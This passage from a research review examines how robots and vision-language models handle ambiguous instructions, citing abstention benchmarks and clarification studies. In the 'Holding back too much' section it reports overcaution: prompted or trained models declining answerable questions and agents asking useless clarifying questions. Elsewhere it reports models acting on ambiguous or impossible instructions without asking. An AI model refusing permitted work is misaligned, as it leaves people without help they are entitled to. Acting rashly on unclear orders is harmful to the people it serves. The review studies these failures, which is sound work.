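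At least 90% of the time, the options the robot keeps will include the right action, as long as new instructions resemble the examples. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although with a poor model the robot will keep more options and ask more often.

The guarantee holds on average over all instructions. A robot whose examples mostly involve mugs and colours could meet the 90% target and still misinterpret most instructions that contain "left". To prevent this, the examples would have to include direction words, and the researchers would have to know what each speaker meant by them. *KnowNo*'s tests of spatial ambiguity used words such as "near" and "next to", which do not specify a side from any viewpoint. The method also does not account for how serious a mistake would be, so someone would have to choose a smaller ε for a full cup than for an empty one.

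Liu and Yang describe several later systems. *CLARA* (2024) classifies commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible before deciding whether to ask. *PROGrasp* (2024) lets people answer in their own words instead of with "yes", "no" or a number. *AmbResVLM* (2025) uses a VLM to detect the ambiguity, write the question and interpret the reply. Understanding an answer such as "my side" or "by the bumper" would require the freer interpretation that *PROGrasp* and *AmbResVLM* offer.

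### Acting when they should hold back

Models that haven't been trained or told to ask for clarification usually don't. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, measured how often models abstain, meaning they decline to answer and say why. They first had 50 people write 500 questions about videos of indoor scenes, and found that 32.4% of the questions lacked information needed to answer them. Their benchmark pairs 1,636 questions that a model should decline with 1,636 that it can answer. Some of the unanswerable questions use a description that fits several objects, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" when there are several white cabinets.

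| | Declined, all unanswerable questions | Declined, when several objects fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 4% |
| People | 91% | 89% |

The models did best when the information was missing, such as the floor area of a bedroom. When several objects could have been meant, they nearly always picked one and answered. This is the closest match to a robot that interprets "left" from one viewpoint without mentioning another.

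Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, found the same pattern when models had to write plans for a robot. Their benchmark has 1,250 pictures and 6,069 instructions on which the robot should hold back. A VLM listed the objects in each picture, and a program used fixed rules and templates to write instructions with problems such as absent objects or impossible tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which was built for planning robot tasks, held back on 16.5%.

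Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was absent and 2.6% when several objects matched the description. GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was choosing one plausible target without asking. A GPT-5.4 model abstained less often as its reasoning effort rose. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads models to devise workarounds. Wu and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced abstention in most of the models they compared.

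Robot policies do even worse. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six policies, one of them a WAM, an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. All six started moving in all 200 runs. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. The sixth usually moved towards the stove and touched it, but rarely completed a task.

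Two of the policies also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". They moved every time, and completed some task in 61.0% and 73.0% of runs. When given a feasible instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, they completed it in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs. The instruction therefore influenced which task the robot did, but the robot moved even when the task was impossible. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the robot always moves after an instruction and never waits.

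None of these three studies has a category for instructions that leave unclear whose left the speaker means. The results on instructions that match several objects apply best, because those instructions also have more than one valid reading. The policy results also apply, since a policy that moves when given no instruction is very unlikely to wait because "left" has three possible meanings.

### Holding back too much

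It is easy to make a model more cautious. Yeke and colleagues told Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in its prompt that it was allowed to hold back, and gave it an example for each category. On 1,000 of the instructions, the rate at which it held back rose from 18.2% to 93.6%. But the robot should hold back on every instruction in this benchmark, so a program that refused everything would score 100%. The experiment doesn't measure how many instructions the model would wrongly refuse with the new prompt.

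Wu and colleagues included answerable questions, and their results suggest that models could wrongly decline many of them. A prompt about when to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 29% to 76%, but the share of its declined questions that were really unanswerable fell from 77% to 57%. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explores buildings declined 99.5% of unanswerable questions, but the reported figures imply that it also declined all 184 answerable ones.

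Models trained to abstain can learn to rely on a question's wording instead of the picture. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain, which raised its accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions from 60% to 87%. Its accuracy was still 86% after training with mismatched pictures, and a small program given only the words scored 85%, so the model had mostly learned which wordings tend to be unanswerable. The same may be true of the models that Ding and colleagues trained on their benchmark, which reached 77% to 83% overall. A language model wrote the benchmark's ambiguous instructions, while people wrote the clear ones meant to look ambiguous, so the two kinds may differ in style.

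Jang and colleagues tried three ways to stop policies from starting without a task. One was to add "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. This stopped none of the six policies, and it cut one policy's success on proper instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. Another was to train a policy to stay still when it had no task. That policy completed no tasks when instructions were empty or meaningless, but it still moved every time an instruction named an absent object.

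The most successful method was a gate that compares the movement planned for the instruction with the one planned for an empty instruction, and stops the robot if the two are nearly the same. It worked for five policies and blocked at most 5% of their valid instructions. For π0.5 it blocked 22.0% of valid instructions and still let through 34.0% of runs in which the instruction was "xxx". The gate wouldn't help with the cup, because "left of the car" normally changes the planned movement whether or not the policy interprets "left" as the speaker meant it.

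Robots can also fail on short instructions that are perfectly clear. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed unnecessary detail from 1,303 instructions, for example shortening "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Human checkers confirmed that each short version still had one meaning. Six agents' success rates fell by an average of 19.65% relative to the full versions, and they produced an empty plan 54.10% more often. An empty plan, like a clarifying question, halts the task, in this case when nothing important is missing. None of these instructions depends on whose left the speaker means, since the checkers accepted only unambiguous ones.

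Zhao and colleagues provide direct evidence about agents asking too many questions. In addition to their own agent, they tested four existing ones, which could ask freely at each step in one condition and faced the same penalties as the researchers' agent in the other.

| Agent | Questions, free | Targets found, free | Questions, with penalties | Targets found, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
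| GTA | 8.3 | 26.7% | 3.4 | 26.0% |
| MapGPT | 8.9 | 15.9% | 3.3 | 16.5% |
| NavGPT | 9.0 | 14.8% | 3.2 | 14.3% |
| COIN | 9.1 | 18.6% | 2.6 | 13.0% |

Three of the agents asked about 60% fewer questions and found almost as many targets, so most of their questions had been useless. The number of targets COIN found fell further, perhaps because it stopped asking about routes. Wu and colleagues also note that in two studies of robots that ask for clarification, from 2024 and 2025, the robots tended to ask too much.

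### Two cups and two lefts

A model that fails to notice there are two matching cups could be better or worse at noticing that "left" has two meanings. It could be worse because a picture with two cups shows both candidates, whereas a picture with one cup and one car shows nothing unusual, so the model has to consider where the speaker is and work out a second place for the cup. The VLMs that Chen and colleagues questioned for AlloEgo-VLM almost never mentioned a viewpoint, which suggests that they don't do this unprompted.

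Agents may notice frame of reference ambiguity more often than ambiguity about which object is meant, because they can detect it from the wording. "The cup" is ambiguous only if there are several cups, but "left of" is always a reason to check the viewpoint. In Ding and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL recognised 49% of spatial ambiguities and 28% of ambiguities involving several similar objects, while AmbiVer recognised 78% and 54%. Their prompt pointed out the direction words, and a developer could easily give a robot the same hint.

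A robot that relied on this warning alone would ask far too often, because it would ask about "left of the ball" even when it stood beside the speaker. Researchers could measure this by giving the same instruction with the robot beside the person and then opposite them, and counting the questions in each position. A robot that understood the problem would ask mainly when it stood opposite. None of the studies here makes that comparison, so they can't show whether any present agent asks about "left" because its view differs from the speaker's.
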